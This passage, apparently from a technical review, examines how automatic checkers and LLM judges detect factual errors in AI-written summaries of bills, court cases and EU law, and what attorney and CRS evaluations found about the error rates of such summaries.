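SummaC uses a general entailment model, while later checkers use models trained specifically to compare a claim with a document. AlignScore (2023) was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering and fact verification. It splits the source into pieces of about 350 tokens, which gives each claim more context than a single sentence would. It then keeps the best score for each summary sentence and averages those scores, as SummaC-ZS does.

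Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) found in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* that the AlignScore metric had trouble with names and numbers. It gave 0.98 to a correct sentence about mountains of "2,000 ft" and 0.02 to the same sentence without the comma. It also gave 0.97 to a sentence that turned Marie Louise into "Mari Louze". These errors are worrying for bills, where amounts appear in several formats and similar names can refer to different bodies.

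LIM-RA is a new version of AlignScore, trained on about a tenth of the data, with extra examples of altered names and of changed or reworded numbers. AUC is the percentage chance that a checker scores a random faithful text above a random unfaithful one. On altered names, AUC was 64 for AlignScore and 85 for LIM-RA. On numbers, it was 86 for AlignScore and 92 for LIM-RA.

*MiniCheck* (2024) trains a checker to handle facts that depend on more than one sentence. For some of the training data, GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences that support a fact only when read together, then wrote documents containing them. For the fact "Ohio is not eligible", a suitable pair would be "A State that has received funds under section 12 is not eligible" and "Ohio received funds under section 12". If either sentence is removed, the document looks almost the same but no longer supports the fact, so the checker learns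 to look for every part of the support.

The largest of the original MiniCheck models has 770 million parameters, which is small for a language model. Its balanced accuracy averaged 74.7% on ten collections of human-labelled claims, mostly written by models, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for AlignScore. GPT-4 cost more than 400 times as much to run as MiniCheck.

The company Vectara offers another trained checker, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which scores a summary from 0 to 1. Vectara's help page *Hallucination evaluation* suggests starting with 0.5 as the pass mark and says that a score of 0.95 means a 95% likelihood that the summary contains no hallucinations.

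Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, compared HHEM with a method that retrieves evidence and has a language model judge it. HHEM took 10 minutes, while the other method took 8 hours to gather evidence and 3 more to judge it. HHEM caught 67% of false answers to short questions but only 32% of faulty summaries. They explain that HHEM scores the whole summary at once, and its correct sentences keep the score high. When they checked summaries in segments and failed any summary with one low-scoring segment, the share of faulty summaries caught rose to 54%, but the share of good summaries that passed fell from 79% to 69%. Someone using HHEM on a bill summary should therefore run it on each sentence separately.

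### Questions and answers

A checker can also turn the summary into a quiz about the source. QuestEval and QAFactEval both follow this procedure:

1. Pick out names and other noun phrases in the summary.
2. For each phrase, have a model write a question that the phrase answers.
3. Have a model answer the question from the source, or report that the source contains no answer.
4. Compare each answer with the original phrase and average the results.

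From Summary A, the program might generate the question "Who must award the grants?" The answer is the Secretary of Commerce in the summary but the Secretary of Labor in the bill. A question about the maximum amount would reveal the extra zero. From Summary C, the program might generate "What does the bill create?" The example bill contains no answer, so the invented registry scores zero.

Comparing the answers is difficult because a correct answer can be worded differently from the source. In *QuestEval*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) used F1, which counts shared words, and noted that "ACL" scores zero against "Association for Computational Linguistics". F1 would also give misleading scores on the example bill. The correct "Labor Department" shares one word with "Secretary of Labor" and scores 0.40, while the wrong "Secretary of Commerce" shares two and scores 0.67. The correct "$5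 million" and the wrong "$50 million" both score zero against "$5,000,000".

*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) replaced word counting with a model trained on human judgments of whether two answers match. Requiring exact matches instead lowered balanced accuracy from 77.5% to 68.4%. Asking only about names lowered it to 66.4%, probably because the summaries contained only three names on average. The choice of question-writing model also made a large difference, but the choice of answering model hardly mattered.

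QAFactEval scored 77.8% and SummaC-Conv 74.3% on nearly the same news collections as before. On the newer, mostly model-written claims in *MiniCheck*, however, QAFactEval averaged 66.5%, slightly below SummaC-ZS at 67.9%.

This method would probably miss the error in Summary D, because the expected answers are noun phrases and the only error is in the verb. The question "Who does the bill allow to award grants?" gets the answer "the Secretary of Labor" from both texts. A question about whether the Secretary has to award them would expose the error, but the program is unlikely to generate it because the answer isn't a noun phrase.

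QuestEval also tries to detect omissions by generating questions from the source and looking for answers in the summary. If $w_q$ is the importance of question $q$ and $p_q$ is the probability that the summary doesn't answer it, this part of the score is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_q w_q\,(1-p_q)}{\sum_q w_q}.$$

The example bill would produce a question such as "Which states are not eligible?", which the example reference doesn't answer. How much this lowers the score depends on $w_q$. QuestEval learned those weights from the questions that news summaries usually answer, so a legislature would need its own weights.

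Recall also counts a question as answered when the answer is wrong. In tests on news, scores based only on questions generated from the summary correlated more strongly with human ratings of faithfulness (0.47) than the combined score did (0.42). It is better to leave recall out when measuring only faithfulness.

### Asking a language model for a verdict

An LLM judge can follow instructions about particular legal errors, which the other checkers can't. A typical procedure splits the summary into single claims and finds the passages of the source that bear on each. The judge then decides whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or leave it open, and quotes the words it relied on. For Summary A, the result should look like this:

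| Claim | Words quoted from the bill | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Secretary of Commerce must award grants | "The Secretary of Labor … shall award grants" | Contradicted |
| The grants go to states | "shall award grants to States" | Supported |
| The maximum is $50 million | "No State may receive more than $5,000,000" | Contradicted |

A program can check that the quotations occur in the bill, and a reviewer can read them in seconds, but they don't prove that the verdict is right. A careless judge could support the first claim by quoting "in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce", which is in the bill. For Summary D, the instructions can require the judge to decide whether each provision requires, permits or forbids an action.

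Early models were poor at explaining the errors they flagged and at looking for only one type of error. For *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) collected over 3,600 explanations from 16 models for summaries the models had flagged. Only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Bard correctly explained the error more than half the time, and nine models did so less than 10% of the time. GPT-3.5 classified summaries more accurately than Claude 1.3 but gave only about half as many correct explanations. When the researchers told models to look for one type of error and ignore four others, most flagged nearly every faulty sentence. Current models follow instructions far better, but a user should still test a prompt about duties and permissions before trusting it.

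The evidence for splitting sentences into smaller claims is weak. In *MiniCheck*, splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy only from 75.3% to 75.6% and doubled the cost, and the paper's own model did slightly worse with splitting. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2025) reports that judging each sentence separately works better than judging a whole paragraph, so the sentence looks like a sensible unit for most purposes. Smaller claims still make it easier to see which part of a long sentence is wrong, but the split must keep each condition with its rule. For example, "States may receive grants unless they have received section 12 funds" should not become a separate claim that all states may receive grants.

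### Rules that depend on other provisions

All these methods work best when the support for a statement is in one place. In legislation it often isn't.

Suppose section 3 of a bill offers grants to "each State", section 40 reads "Section 3 shall not apply to a jurisdiction in default", and a summary states that every state can get a grant. A search for relevant passages will return section 3, because it shares words with the claim, but may well miss section 40, which mentions neither states nor grants. An LLM judge that receives only section 3 will approve the claim. Giving the judge the whole bill avoids the search problem if the text fits in its context window, though the judge may still overlook a short exception in a long document.

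Definitions can cause both false alarms and missed errors. If section 2 defines "State" to include Puerto Rico, then "Puerto Rico could receive a grant" is correct, but no single sentence supports it, and SummaC would probably flag it. If section 2 defines "small business" as one with up to 1,500 employees, a summary that just says "small businesses" will pass every check because the words match, but a reader will probably picture a much smaller firm. MiniCheck's training should help with the Puerto Rico sentence, but *MiniCheck* acknowledges that none of its tests involved pieces of evidence that were far apart.

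When a bill amends a statute by reference, some of the text needed to check a summary is in the statute rather than the bill. Given only the bill, SummaC and QAFactEval would probably flag a correct explanation of the change as unsupported. An LLM judge might do the same, or it might approve the explanation based on what it learned in training, which is worse because that version of the law may be out of date. The checker therefore needs the statute being amended as well as the bill.

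Limits on input length make these checks harder. Agarwal (2024), in *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains*, criticised AlignScore's limit of 512 tokens and trained models that accept about 2,000. An average act in EUR-Lex-Sum is still about six times too long for those models, at roughly 12,000 tokens. AlignScore would cut such an act into about 35 pieces and compare each summary sentence with one piece at a time, so it couldn't use a definition in the second piece to interpret the thirtieth.

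### Planted errors and real ones

Researchers need summaries with known errors to test a checker, and an easy way to get them is to insert the errors deliberately. In FactCC, a collection from 2020, a program applies fixed rules to a correct sentence, swapping a name, number, date or pronoun, or adding a negation. SummEdits, which Laban and colleagues built in 2023, uses a more careful procedure. A person first confirms that a summary is faithful, a language model makes many small edits to it, and the same person labels each edited version. The original of one summary said that European Commission staff must delete TikTok from their work devices, and the edited version said that they need not, much like the error in Summary D.

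Having people mark errors in model-written summaries is expensive. FRANK contains 2,246 news summaries by nine systems, and three crowd workers marked each one for seven types of error. FactCC also has a smaller human-marked part.

Checkers that do well on planted errors can do much worse on real ones. The balanced accuracies below, in percent, are from the 2023 tests by Laban and colleagues.

| Checker | Errors planted by FactCC | News summaries, human-marked | Dialogue summaries, human-marked |
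|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 96.8 | 71.6 | 62.7 |
| QAFactEval | 93.6 | 73.9 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 73.6 | 68.4 |

One likely reason is that errors planted by rule are all alike. Each changes only one detail of a sentence, while a model may merge two provisions or drop a condition. SummaC-Conv had also learned its weights from FactCC's planted errors, so a high score for that version would be no surprise. Laban and colleagues, who built SummaC, also tested a classifier trained only on those errors. It scored 75.9% on FactCC's own human-marked summaries but 59.4% on FRANK, where SummaC-Conv reached 81.6%.

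Faulty human labels account for part of the drop. GPT-4 flagged 101 news summaries that people had labeled faithful, and on inspection 80 of its explanations pointed to a real error.

Planted errors can make good training material if they are realistic enough. About 14,000 of the main MiniCheck model's 35,000 training examples were artificial. Training AlignScore further on those 14,000 alone raised its balanced accuracy on the human-labelled claims from 70.4% to 72.7%. Alfano and colleagues had a model rewrite documents to contradict the originals, then summarise the altered versions. The model then learned from its own correct verdicts on those summaries. This method raised one 7-billion-parameter model's balanced accuracy on FRANK from 75.0% to 86.0%.

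SummEdits also includes a rare test on legislation: 853 summaries of BillSum bills, of which 361 are faithful. Wang and colleagues ran several checkers on them in 2024, with these AUC scores (50 is chance):

| Checker | Bills | Average of all ten subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Name matching | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| SummaC | 54.5 | 59.6 |
| QAFactEval | 56.9 | 69.4 |
| QuestEval | 59.8 | 57.6 |
| AlignScore | 61.6 | 80.6 |
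| LIM-RA | 72.1 | 84.6 |

Bills were the hardest of the ten subjects for both AlignScore and LIM-RA. The extra training on names and numbers raised the score on bills by almost three points but the average by only 0.2, which suggests that those details cause some of the difficulty. Long sources and cross-references may also contribute, though the study didn't test this. A checker's score on news is a poor guide to its score on bills.

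In the study by Deroy and colleagues, SummaC also scored Legal-Pegasus's summaries of UK judgments higher than GPT-3.5's, but the law students found GPT-3.5's more accurate.

### How reliable LLM judges have been

The hardest test of the older checkers was *FaithBench*, from 2024. It contains 660 summaries of short passages by ten models of that year, with errors marked mainly by specialists. GPT-4 Turbo had a balanced accuracy of 58%, HHEM 56% and the MiniCheck models between 50% and 55%. The checkers would do better in ordinary use, because the researchers chose passages on whose summaries a set of popular checkers had disagreed. But the results show that when checkers disagree, relying on any one of them is little better than chance.

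Results from 2025 vary widely with the test. On FRANK, Alfano and colleagues measured 87.5% for Qwen2.5 72B, a large open model, and 84.6% for a newer 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. But FRANK's summaries come from systems from 2021 or earlier, and Agarwal notes that old systems made obvious errors, which inflate a checker's score. *SummExecEdit* (2024), whose planted errors are subtler, reports 73% for the best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. No judge scored above 0.49 out of 1 on detecting and explaining the errors together.

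Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and o3-mini to mark errors in 496 short advertisements that a model had written from hotel descriptions. Two crowd workers also marked errors in each advertisement. For the longer descriptions, the two sets of workers marked 176 and 154 errors, GPT-4o marked 258, and Gemma 3 marked 85. For the shorter ones, the workers marked 144 and 161, GPT-4o marked 298, and Gemma 3 marked 93. o3-mini marked very few errors, but those it marked were accurate. GPT-4o often gave nonsensical reasons, and telling the models to be more lenient made them mark more errors.

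The human marks were unreliable. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, and when experts reviewed a sample, slightly over half of the marked passages contained no error. The marks therefore can't be used to measure how accurate each judge was. However, GPT-4o reported about three times as many errors as Gemma 3 in the same texts, so two studies may report different error rates for model-written summaries only because they used different judges.

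Simpler checks did surprisingly well on a smaller set of these advertisements. Scores from a recent entailment model had a correlation of 0.67 with the share of people who saw an error, and a count of the words shared with the hotel description had a correlation of 0.63. The correlation for an older entailment model was only 0.08, so the choice of model matters as much here as it does for judges. Word counting probably worked because many of the errors were additions, and it would do little to catch a name in the wrong role.

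The 2026 studies described earlier had more encouraging but still mixed results. In *LLM-ReSum*, LLM judges did better than ROUGE. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, GPT-5 caught most misstatements of court decisions but raised many false alarms. On bills, four automatic checkers agreed only weakly with attorneys, as the next section describes.

### Cost, length and blind spots

The costs below are from *MiniCheck* and cover about 13,000 claims at 2024 prices.

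| Method | Cost | Source text it compares at once | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | $0.85 | One sentence | Exceptions elsewhere in the bill; a duty turned into permission |
| AlignScore | $0.20 | About 350 tokens | Slightly altered names; limits set in another piece |
| MiniCheck | $0.24 | A passage or short document | Possibly conditions in distant sections, which its tests didn't cover |
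| HHEM | Not in the comparison; runs on an ordinary computer | The text supplied, with one overall score | One bad sentence in a long summary |
| QAFactEval | $1.87 | As much as its answering model accepts | Changed verbs |
| LLM judge (GPT-4) | $107, or $212 with claims split | A whole bill, with current models | Exceptions outside the passages it receives; other errors vary by model |

That comparison doesn't include QuestEval, but in the earlier news tests QuestEval processed about 23 documents a minute, while SummaC processed over 430. Of these methods, only QuestEval checks for omissions, through its questions about the source. Checklists such as those in Gavel, which a later section covers, can also help find them.

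At those prices, checking ten sentences for each of 10,000 bills would have cost about $820 with GPT-4, or less than a cent per sentence, and about $2 with MiniCheck. Real costs would be higher for both, because most bills are longer than the documents in that test. The difference may decide which method an office uses if it tracks every bill in the country, but for someone checking one summary, the time it takes to read the result matters much more than the price of either method.

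## How often errors have been found in summaries of bills

The most direct evidence of how often model-written bill summaries are wrong comes from lawyers who read them. For *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024) paid attorneys to compare summaries with bills sentence by sentence. The attorneys found a problem in roughly one sentence in nine, though the models are now very old. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has since disclosed a far larger test, in which under 3% of model-written summaries met its standards. The two results aren't directly comparable, because CRS judged whole summaries rather than individual sentences.

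### Two attorneys and 50 bills

Ramprasad and colleagues drew 50 bills at random from BillSum's test set, along with 50 news articles and 50 medical papers. GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, a smaller open model from Google, each summarised all of them, giving 100 summaries for each kind of text. The prompt contained only the text, labelled "Article" even when it was a bill, and a request for a summary, with no example summaries.

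Two attorneys, with backgrounds in civil litigation and public policy, read the bill summaries. Linguists read the news summaries, and doctors read the medical ones. All of them marked each sentence that contained information the source didn't state and a reader couldn't readily infer from it. The averages below cover both Flan-T5-XL and GPT-3.5. Flan-T5-XL made more errors overall.

| Source | Sentences in the source | Sentences in the summary | Inconsistent sentences per summary | Share inconsistent |
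|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 26.4 | 3.43 | 0.44 | 13% |
| Bills | 78.4 | 3.59 | 0.38 | 11% |
| Medical papers | 80.0 | 4.01 | 0.16 | 4% |

Ramprasad and colleagues were surprised that news summaries had the highest error rate. But the gap between news and bills is small and could easily be chance, because there were only about 350 summary sentences for each. The lower rate for medical papers is less likely to be chance.

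Someone reading a whole summary will care more about the chance that it contains any error. If each sentence independently had an 11% chance of containing an error, about one bill summary in three would have at least one. The attorneys also counted only problems in the text of the summaries, which reduced 78 sentences to fewer than four and so left out most of the bill.

The bills were also fairly short. BillSum had already excluded long bills, and GPT-3.5's limit of 4,096 tokens excluded a few more from the test set. The 11% figure therefore applies to short summaries of short and medium-length bills, written by two models from 2023 or earlier with one basic prompt.

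### How far the attorneys agreed

The two attorneys gave the same verdict on 79% of sentences, which is less impressive than it sounds. Most sentences are fine, so two people who marked a few at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. On bills, kappa was 0.17, not far above the zero that chance alone would give. On news, it was 0.65.

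Ramprasad and colleagues attribute the low kappa values to the rarity of errors, which raises $p_e$ and so makes a high kappa hard to reach. This is a good explanation for the medical papers, where kappa was 0.11, but it is weaker for bills, because news summaries had a similar share of sentences with errors and the linguists agreed much more on those summaries.

The two agreement figures also allow a rough estimate of what each attorney marked. Working backwards from 0.79 and 0.17, both attorneys marked the same sentence only about 3% or 4% of the time, while at least one of them marked about 25% of sentences. Someone who trusts only the errors that both lawyers saw would therefore report a rate of around 4%, and someone who counts every doubt would report 25%. The published 11% lies between the two. (The same arithmetic implies an average of about 14% per attorney, so the published averages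 probably come from a slightly different calculation.)

The attorneys agreed better on which summaries had a problem than on which sentence contained it, giving the same verdict on 72% of summaries, with a kappa of 0.37. Those figures imply that each attorney found fault with about a third of the summaries, which fits the estimate from the sentence rate.

One competent lawyer might mark the example reference as wrong for leaving out the excluded states, while another might pass it. Even two people who mark the same sentence may have different reasons. For one news summary about a book prize, one annotator objected to the words "in the English language", which the article didn't support, and the other objected to a first name that wasn't in the article.

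### Misreadings and additions

In a second round, the annotators sorted the errors into misrepresentations of the source and additions to it, then searched the web to classify the additions as true, outdated or false. News summaries contained more additions, but most errors in summaries of bills and medical papers were misrepresentations. This fits what Ravichander and colleagues later found in summaries by somewhat newer models, where misrepresentations greatly outnumbered additions.

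A few errors fitted none of the classes. Annotators' comments describe these as sentences that contained no specific misreading but gave a misleading overall impression, for example by presenting a specific provision as a general one. This is an easy mistake to make with bills, because many provisions apply only to certain people or places. The attorneys agreed no better on the type of error than on its location (kappa was 0.17 for both), so the finding that misreadings were the most common type is more reliable than any exact proportion.

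Ramprasad and colleagues suggest that the models added more to news summaries because they had learned more about the news in training. To test this, they gave each model only a title and asked for an overview of the topic, then used ROUGE-L recall to measure how much of the actual text the overview reproduced. Both models reproduced more of the news articles than of the bills or medical papers. A search of C4, a large collection of web pages that Google used to train the T5 models, also found more pages on the news stories.

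Document length affects recall in the overview test. A bill in the sample has about three times as many sentences as a news article, so an overview of a given length can match a smaller share of the bill, and recall will be lower however much the model knows. The C4 search avoids this problem but depends on search terms that the researchers chose by hand. They present their explanation as a conjecture, which seems appropriate.

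If the conjecture holds, newer models might add more to bill summaries than GPT-3.5 did, because they know more law. But current models nearly always followed the supplied document in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. It's hard to say which effect is stronger without an up-to-date count.

Copying may also explain some of the differences. Summaries that reused more three-word sequences from the source tended to have fewer errors, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for news but only 0.38 for bills and 0.16 for medical papers.

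### Automatic checkers on the same summaries

Ramprasad and colleagues also scored the summaries with four of the automatic checkers described earlier. The table gives the rank correlation between each checker's scores and the annotators' marks.

| Checker | News | Bills | Medical papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| QAFactEval | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
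| QuestEval | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.03 |

Every checker did much worse on bills than on news. The near-zero values for medical papers are less informative, because those summaries had very few errors to rank.

The low correlation on bills may arise because the checkers perform poorly on legislation, or because the attorneys' marks are too unreliable for any checker to match. Even a perfect checker can't agree closely with two people who disagree with each other. The SummEdits results support the first explanation, because SummaC and QAFactEval did little better than chance on bills even with more carefully checked labels. Both explanations are probably true, so a low correlation on bills doesn't reflect the checker's quality alone.

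### The Congressional Research Service test

On 25 June 2026, CRS director Karen Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that the service had tried six models on about 1,000 bills. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026) reported that less than 3% of the results met the service's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. The newsletter First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match* reported that there were 3,000 summaries, all reviewed by CRS employees. Together, these figures imply that fewer than 90 summaries met the standards. They also imply an average of about three summaries per bill, so the six models can't all have summarised every bill.

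The 3% is the share of summaries that met all four standards, so the other 97% did not necessarily contain factual errors. An accurate summary would fail if it dwelt on minor provisions or used loaded language. If 40% of summaries met each standard independently of the others, only 2.6% would meet all four. In practice a bad summary probably fails several standards at once, but the share that were accurate could still be far above 3%.

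The attorneys' count gives another reason to doubt that factual errors caused nearly all the failures. If the CRS summaries ran to ten sentences each and accuracy were the only standard, about 30% of all sentences would have to be wrong for only 3% of summaries to pass. That is nearly three times the rate the attorneys found. The models were probably no worse than GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, so either many summaries failed on the other standards or CRS applies a stricter test of accuracy.

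CRS may well apply a stricter test. According to First Branch Forecast, Donfried said a CRS summary has to describe both what a bill does and how it would change the law. Donfried disclosed little about the method, so it isn't clear whether the models received the statutes the bills would amend.

Some accounts of the hearing obscure these distinctions. Legis1, a political news site, opened its report by saying that under 3% of the summaries met CRS's "accuracy standards", though it listed all four further down. It is a mistake to quote the 3% as an accuracy rate.

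The age of the models matters as much as the standards. Donfried's written testimony, as First Branch Forecast describes it, dates the testing to fiscal 2024, which ran from October 2023 to September 2024. FedScoop reported that the testing took place over two years, which might suggest that it continued until shortly before the hearing. First Branch Forecast also says that the service used the free versions of popular products.

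Other records support the earlier date. The Committee on House Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* mentions that the Library of Congress, CRS's parent body, was already experimenting with machine-written bill summaries in October 2023. At a hearing on 20 March 2024, CRS's interim director, Robert Newlen, said that CRS was exploring five models for bill summaries "as we speak" and had criteria for them to meet (U.S. House of Representatives transcript). The test therefore probably covered free products from about the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the public heard of it in 2026.

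### What CRS and its critics conclude

First Branch Forecast argues that nobody can properly evaluate the result without knowing how CRS ran the test, and raises the possibility that newer tools would do better. The newsletter also points out that waiting has a downside, because twelve analysts write the summaries and thousands of bills get one late or not at all.

CRS still sees uses for AI in summarizing bills. In an exchange published by the Committee on House Administration, Donfried said that AI may not be able to produce a bill summary "out of the gate", so the service has divided the work into steps. One early use would be identifying which bills are heading for a vote, so that analysts can summarize those first. Donfried's written testimony lists seven such uses, according to First Branch Forecast, and CRS expects them to let the same staff produce significantly more summaries.

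CRS might later use a model to write the summaries. It has asked for $1.6 million a year, partly to hire five data scientists and developers. The Library separately wants $5.4 million for an AI platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). Donfried told the committee that CRS could use such a platform to train a model on legislative data, then use the model for bill summaries.

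In October 2024, just after the reported test period ended, the Committee on House Administration (2024) strongly encouraged CRS to prioritize AI bill summaries and to consider other technical approaches in the meantime.

The critics are right that the 3% is very weak evidence about current models. CRS still has good reason not to publish unreviewed drafts, because older models' failure isn't evidence that newer ones would succeed. In fiscal 2027, CRS and the Library plan to try ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot, and Legis1 reports that the comparison will last 12 months. This comparison would be much more useful than the last test if CRS published the accuracy pass rate separately, along with the prompts and model versions.

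### The review of Politico Pro's summaries

In January 2024, Politico announced AI-generated bill summaries for subscribers to Politico Pro, its paid policy service, according to FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries*. At the March hearing, Newlen said that CRS had checked some examples for accuracy and that "they did not pass the test".

Unlike the 3%, this verdict concerns accuracy alone, and it comes from the office that writes the official summaries. But Newlen didn't say how many summaries CRS had checked, how it chose them or what was wrong with them. The remark shows that experts found errors in summaries from a product already on sale. It isn't enough to estimate how often this happened, and the product may have changed considerably since.

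### Results for newer models

*Thomson* gives the most recent scores. It compares competitors' models with a family of models that Thomson Reuters, the legal publisher, built by further training open models. The tests include BillSum. In the main results, ten large models have combined scores for legal summarisation between 82.5% and 90.0%, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.3% and the publisher's own large model at 90.0%.

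Small models do about as well. Google's Gemma 4 31B scores 89.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 84.3. Gemma 4 31B scores nearly the same as Claude Opus 4.8 on summarising, but on a different legal test with longer pieces of work, it scores only 34.2 and Opus 4.8 scores 86.9.

The combined scores could mean that summarising a legal text is now easy enough for even a small model to do well, or that the scoring doesn't detect the kinds of mistake that separate a strong model from a weak one, such as a missed exception. The publisher also has an interest in the result, although every model received identical prompts through the same test software.

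A combined score can hide a serious weakness in accuracy, so a score of 90 doesn't mean that 10% of the summaries contain errors. If accuracy counted for a fifth of the marks, a model could lose half of its accuracy marks and still score 90 by doing everything else perfectly. These results are good evidence that current models write competent legal summaries, but they can't replace a count of false statements.

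George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) describes a smaller trial. Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick used ChatGPT and Grok on one bill, the FoRGED Act, a Senate proposal to overhaul how the Department of Defense buys equipment. The models wrote plain-language summaries, detailed notes and comparisons with past reforms. Beutel and Nicewick wanted to learn whether the models could help with research and drafting, and the university calls the results promising. Output that is promising for that purpose could still contain quite a few errors, particularly if an expert is going to edit it.

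### Why the figures don't fit on one scale

The tests behind the 11%, the 3% and the 90 differ too much for these figures to show a trend.

| Test | Age of the models | What the figure measures | What a summary can lose marks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramprasad and colleagues | 2023 or earlier | Share of sentences | Statements the bill doesn't support |
| CRS | Reportedly fiscal 2024 | Share of whole summaries | Inaccuracy, incoherence, irrelevance or bias |
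| *Thomson* | Mostly 2026 | Combined score for legal summarisation | Any weakness that the grading covers |

Length alone can greatly change the share of summaries that contain an error. If 11% of sentences had errors, about a third of summaries with three or four sentences would contain at least one, compared with about two-thirds of those with ten sentences. A test that passes or fails whole summaries will therefore make a model look worse if it writes more, even if its error rate per sentence stays the same.

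The judges differ as well. The two attorneys read the same summaries with the same instructions but disagreed on about a fifth of the sentences. CRS employees were deciding whether a summary was fit to publish under the service's name, so they would presumably reject one for faults that an attorney looking only for unsupported statements would ignore.

Repeating the attorneys' exercise with a current model would be the most direct way to get a comparable number, and it needn't cost much. Ramprasad and colleagues spent about $3,000 on annotation for all three subjects and paid the attorneys $40 an hour, so annotating the bill summaries probably cost around $1,000.

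## How often errors have been found in summaries of judgments and EU law

Researchers have checked EU law summaries by 2026 models one statement at a time, so this evidence is much newer than the attorneys' count for US bills. Liu and colleagues found that about 21% of the statements in model-written summaries failed an automatic check against the act, compared with 15% in the official summaries. In summaries of US court cases, omission was the more obvious problem. The six commercial models in the main test left out 41% to 51% of the facts in an expert's summary.

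### Statements in summaries of EU acts

Liu and colleagues took 188 acts from EUR-Lex-Sum in each of the 24 official languages and had five models summarise every version. Four checking programs then split each summary into individual claims, and GPT-5.4 checked whether the act supported each one. The table gives the average share of supported claims.

| Summary | Claims supported by the act |
|---|---|
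| Official summary | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 78.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77.9% |

GPT-5.4 doesn't seem to have favoured its own summaries, since it ranked them fourth among the five models.

These figures should not be read as error rates. It is unlikely that 15% of the statements in official EU summaries are wrong. Some of that 15% probably describe acts missing from the paired source, and GPT-5.4 presumably rejected some correct paraphrases. The models saw only the paired act, so missing acts can't explain the failures in their summaries. If every official summary covered just one act, the official summaries would probably lead the models by more than six points.

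Human raters also scored the official summaries higher for faithfulness than the models' average, by 0.38 points on a scale of 1 to 5, in a test on 24 acts, one per language. The models may have seen those summaries in training, so Liu and colleagues also paid crowd workers to write new ones, with up to two hours for each act and no AI tools. The new summaries scored 0.44 points higher than the models' summaries. Neither the writers nor the raters had to be lawyers, so the raters may have missed some legal errors.

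The models made errors even though the prompt included instructions to keep obligations, permissions and recommendations distinct, to copy the numbers of articles and regulations exactly, and to add nothing from outside the act. Liu and colleagues don't sort the failed claims by type, so it isn't clear how many misstated an obligation as a permission.

Scores also varied by language, broadly in line with the resources available for each. But this comparison used a version of the check that also searched the web, and search engines may index some EU legal texts poorly. A summary in a smaller language could therefore score lower without being worse, because the checker found too little evidence or GPT-5.4 read the language less well.

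Liu and colleagues took their printed examples of errors from summaries of their own unpublished paper rather than of legal texts. They had each model summarise the paper in 100 to 200 words and found eight errors, with at least one in every summary. Claude reported eight metrics instead of seven, Gemini changed the name of a checking program from FaStFact to "FactCheck", and GPT-5.4 named the wrong model as the closest to the human writers. One paper is a tiny sample, but reviewers of bill summaries also have to look for wrong numbers and names.

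### Required facts in US court cases

*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 US civil rights cases, most of them from 2025. For each case, the models summarised the whole file of complaints, motions and rulings, which ran from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. The files come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a public website where legal experts spend one to four hours on each summary.

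The test uses a checklist of 26 items that a summary should cover where they apply, such as the filing date, the parties, the remedy sought and the terms of any settlement. It has four steps:

1. A language model goes through the expert's summary and lists the value or values it gives for each item, with the supporting words.
2. It does the same for the model-written summary.
3. It compares the two. A single value gets 1 point if it equals the expert's, half a point if one contains the other, and 0 if they differ. For lists, it matches the entries one by one.
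4. A program pools the results. Precision is the share of the model's values that match the expert's, and recall is the share of the expert's values that the model's summary includes.

Suppose a checklist for bills had items for the official who awards the grants, the maximum, the recipients, any exclusions and any new body. The example reference contains the first three: the Secretary of Labor, $5 million and the states.

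| Summary | Values that match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong agency and amount | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| B: correct paraphrase | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C: invented registry | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Example reference plus the true exclusion | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

This is far better than ROUGE, which ranked Summary B last. But like ROUGE, the checklist penalises the true exclusion exactly as much as the invented registry.

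The results for the six commercial models and the best open one are below, in percent.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 476 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.4 | 59.3 | 56.9 | 559 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.6 | 53.5 | 56.3 | 695 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 62.4 | 52.6 | 55.3 | 586 |
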